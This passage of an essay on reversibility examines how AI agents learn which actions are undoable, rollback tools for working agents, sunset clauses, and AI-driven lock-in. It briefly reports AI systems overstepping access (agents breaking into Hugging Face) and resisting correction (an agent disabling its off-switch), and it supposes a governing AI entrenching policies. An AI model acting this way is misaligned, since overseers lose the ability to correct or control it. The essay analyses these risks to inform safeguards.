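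In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues had agents learn from experience which actions they could undo. The agent looks at pairs of events and learns to put them in chronological order. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. If two events come in either order about equally often, the agent can probably move back and forth between them.

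*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) lists four weaknesses of this method. The method depends on what the agent happened to try, judges reversibility within a fixed period, applies one threshold to every situation, and never undoes anything. The first three would affect a governing AI's judgment of the school reform. If the AI looked only five years ahead, it would see schools that could still switch back. And if no country had ever reversed such a reform, the AI could not tell from its records whether the reform was impossible to undo or nobody had tried.

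One method estimates the chance of getting back to the previous state within a set number of steps, and returns the agent to that state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a simple game where the agent walks along a cliff, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8%. The game lets the agent undo a step without penalty, which no government can do.

### Undoing what working agents do

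AI agents now change files, databases and access rights for real users, so there is better evidence on whether undoing a change works. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has done to the outside world. Developers can always roll back an agent's knowledge by cutting its context, the text it is working from, but they can undo only some of its actions. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives agents a tool that returns them to an earlier state but lets them keep a lesson about what went wrong.

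*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a long-term memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and says that reversing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. Two common tests check whether an agent's action was correct but not whether anyone could undo a wrong one.

According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system prepares a compensating action for each step of a task and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails. Legislators could similarly require every reform to come with a draft plan for its reversal. Reverse order makes sense when later reforms build on earlier ones, but in the earlier repeal model, repealing the newest reforms first left 700 reforms permanent instead of 650.

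*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes. The examples in the last column apply those classes to government.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Government example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Act | Calculating an average from its own records |
| Restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft |
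| Compensable | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Overcharging a fee and refunding it |
| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Retraining all class teachers as tutors |
| Irreversible | Nothing is enough | Never act alone | Publishing medical records |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, whoever restores it has the authority to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A law almost always fails the last condition because people start acting on it as soon as it takes effect, so hardly any reform can be fully undone.

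Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether documented ways of undoing an action worked. In one test, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph of it. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the colleague's work every time. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's, but when both had changed the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. In another test, a standard command for undoing the agent's last change to a code project removed a colleague's later change and left the agent's in place.

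Governments would have the same problem on a larger scale. Over thirty years, parents, employers and universities would adapt to the reformed schools, and a return to the old ones would undo some of that adaptation. The tests were small and used cases chosen to expose problems, so they show how an undo can fail but not how often.

The classes are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with 75 of the draft ratings, made 67 more cautious and made six less cautious.

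Asking a person before each risky action also burdens supervisors. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded tasks and counted how often their rules would have stopped the agent to ask for approval. Of 770 harmless tasks that the agent had completed successfully, 651 would have needed at least one approval. An AI making thousands of reforms a year could send its supervisors more requests than they can review, and they might start approving them without reading.

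AI developers' published rules take a similar approach. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, models should prefer methods that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, and should report side effects, beforehand if possible. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models calls for particular caution before destructive actions, since pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile then. Both documents deal mainly with actions whose damage is soon visible, such as deleting data. They also guide a model without physically restraining it, and OpenAI had already published such rules when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

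### Laws that expire and trials that end

Legislatures have their own automatic undo, the *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless they renew it. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act. In 2006 it made fourteen permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Britain's Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act of 1974 until it passed a permanent replacement in 2000.

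Some laws do expire. The US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it. Famous cases like these can't show how often legislatures renew expiring laws, but they show that renewal can become routine.

Slow harms weaken sunset clauses further. With a five-year clause, the school reform would come up for renewal in years 5, 10, 15 and 20. Test scores would be higher each time, and nobody would detect the damage to adults until year 22. Even a careful legislature would have renewed the reform four times by then. If each of an AI's 10,000 reforms a year had a five-year clause, legislators would also face up to 10,000 renewals a year from the sixth year onwards. They could approve them with little scrutiny or let useful reforms lapse.

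A temporary trial works well when effects appear and disappear quickly. Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre from January to July 2006, and traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of that traffic returned when the charge stopped. Residents then voted narrowly for the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. Turning the charge on and off provided evidence of its effects, but doing the same with the school reform would take decades for each switch.

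Places that never adopt a reform provide a comparison group and can also preserve the means of undoing it. If each school that still uses class teaching can train the staff of one more school every year, the number of such schools doubles each year. A country that kept 1 school in 16 could then convert all the others back in four years. If it kept 1 in 100, this would take almost seven years, and if it kept none, there would be no schools left to train the others.

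### How an AI could make arrangements last

Human institutions drift as officials retire, judges reinterpret old rules, and new generations of voters want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could stop this drift by perfectly preserving a detailed statement of values, which AI-run institutions could then pursue for at least millions of years.

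Digital storage makes the claim about preservation plausible. Suppose each copy of a document has a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and a majority of copies corrects the rest. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is about 0.03%, and with five it is about 0.001%. The claim that an institution could stay in power for that long is much stronger, because the institution would have to survive rivals and disasters as well as copying errors. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* lists lock-in as one of the weakest points in its author's own argument about AI and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

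A governing AI with slightly incomplete values could unintentionally cause a smaller lock-in, whereas a succession of human ministers might have corrected the omission by accident.

Speed adds to this danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and force people to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the participants would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within a day.

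Some decisions cannot wait for a well-meaning superintelligence to settle them, because some opportunities close before it arrives and early decisions set precedents. A reversibility requirement must also be in place early. To be able to undo a school reform, a government would have to keep its old schools running from the first day, before anyone knew whether it would need them.

### What can go wrong with an undo

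A series of choices that are each easy to reverse can end in something permanent. On the day of the school reform, the government could still return to class teaching. After that, the AI does nothing while the teachers retire, and doing nothing carries no penalty under a stepwise baseline. Unless the AI had simulated the retirements before it made the reform, no single decision would count as irreversible. Supervisors could catch this by also comparing the country with its state on a fixed date, and investigating when returning to that state would take longer. They should use the comparison as a warning and not as a target for the AI, or it might try to stop harmless changes, as the agent that took away the sushi did.

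A plan to reverse a decision may fail if nobody has practised it. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software code, deleted part of its main database by mistake. The company had five methods of backing up or copying its data, and none was working reliably. It recovered only because someone happened to make a copy six hours earlier. A government that relied on a plan to restore class teaching could test the plan by converting a few schools back every year.

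Keeping an old system also costs money. The United States switched off Loran-C, a network of radio beacons for navigation, in 2010 because satellites had replaced it and it cost about $35 million a year. In 2018 Congress ordered a new land-based backup for the satellites' timing signals, if funds were available. Economists call the most that such a backup is worth its option value. If there is a 2% chance that a country will need its old schools, and having them ready would then save 1,000 units of harm, keeping them is worth at most 20 units, before any discount for time.

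The requirement could also block good reforms. In the school case, keeping 1 school in 16 under the old system would affect about 31,000 children a year, who would miss out if tutoring turned out to be better. The requirement could even rule out eradicating a disease, which can't be undone and which few people would want to undo.

Easy reversal also makes good reforms less secure. A lobby that lost out could get a useful pollution rule repealed, and companies may be slow to buy cleaner equipment if they expect that to happen. In the early 2010s, Spain cut the subsidies it had promised to existing solar plants, and many investors took it to international arbitration. One compromise is to keep a reform easy to repeal until its results are known, and then make repeal harder. For slow harms, though, a government would have to wait decades before taking that second step.

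### What should be hard to reverse

The means of noticing and correcting mistakes have the strongest case for permanent protection. These include elections, courts that can stop the AI, an independent office that runs its own surveys, and the schools or other services kept as a fallback. If a governing AI could repeal these as easily as a parking rule, every other reversal would depend on the AI allowing it. Turner and colleagues' off-switch test is a small-scale example, since an agent that disables the switch also prevents its designers from fixing any other mistake.

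Some constitutions already protect certain principles from amendment while leaving ordinary policies open to change. Germany's, for example, forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity, democracy or the federal system.

But people can also entrench the wrong thing. Article V of the US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Protecting only procedures would avoid mistakes of that kind, but procedures can become outdated too. Article V also bars depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, a rule still in force although the most populous state now has more than sixty times as many people as the least populous.
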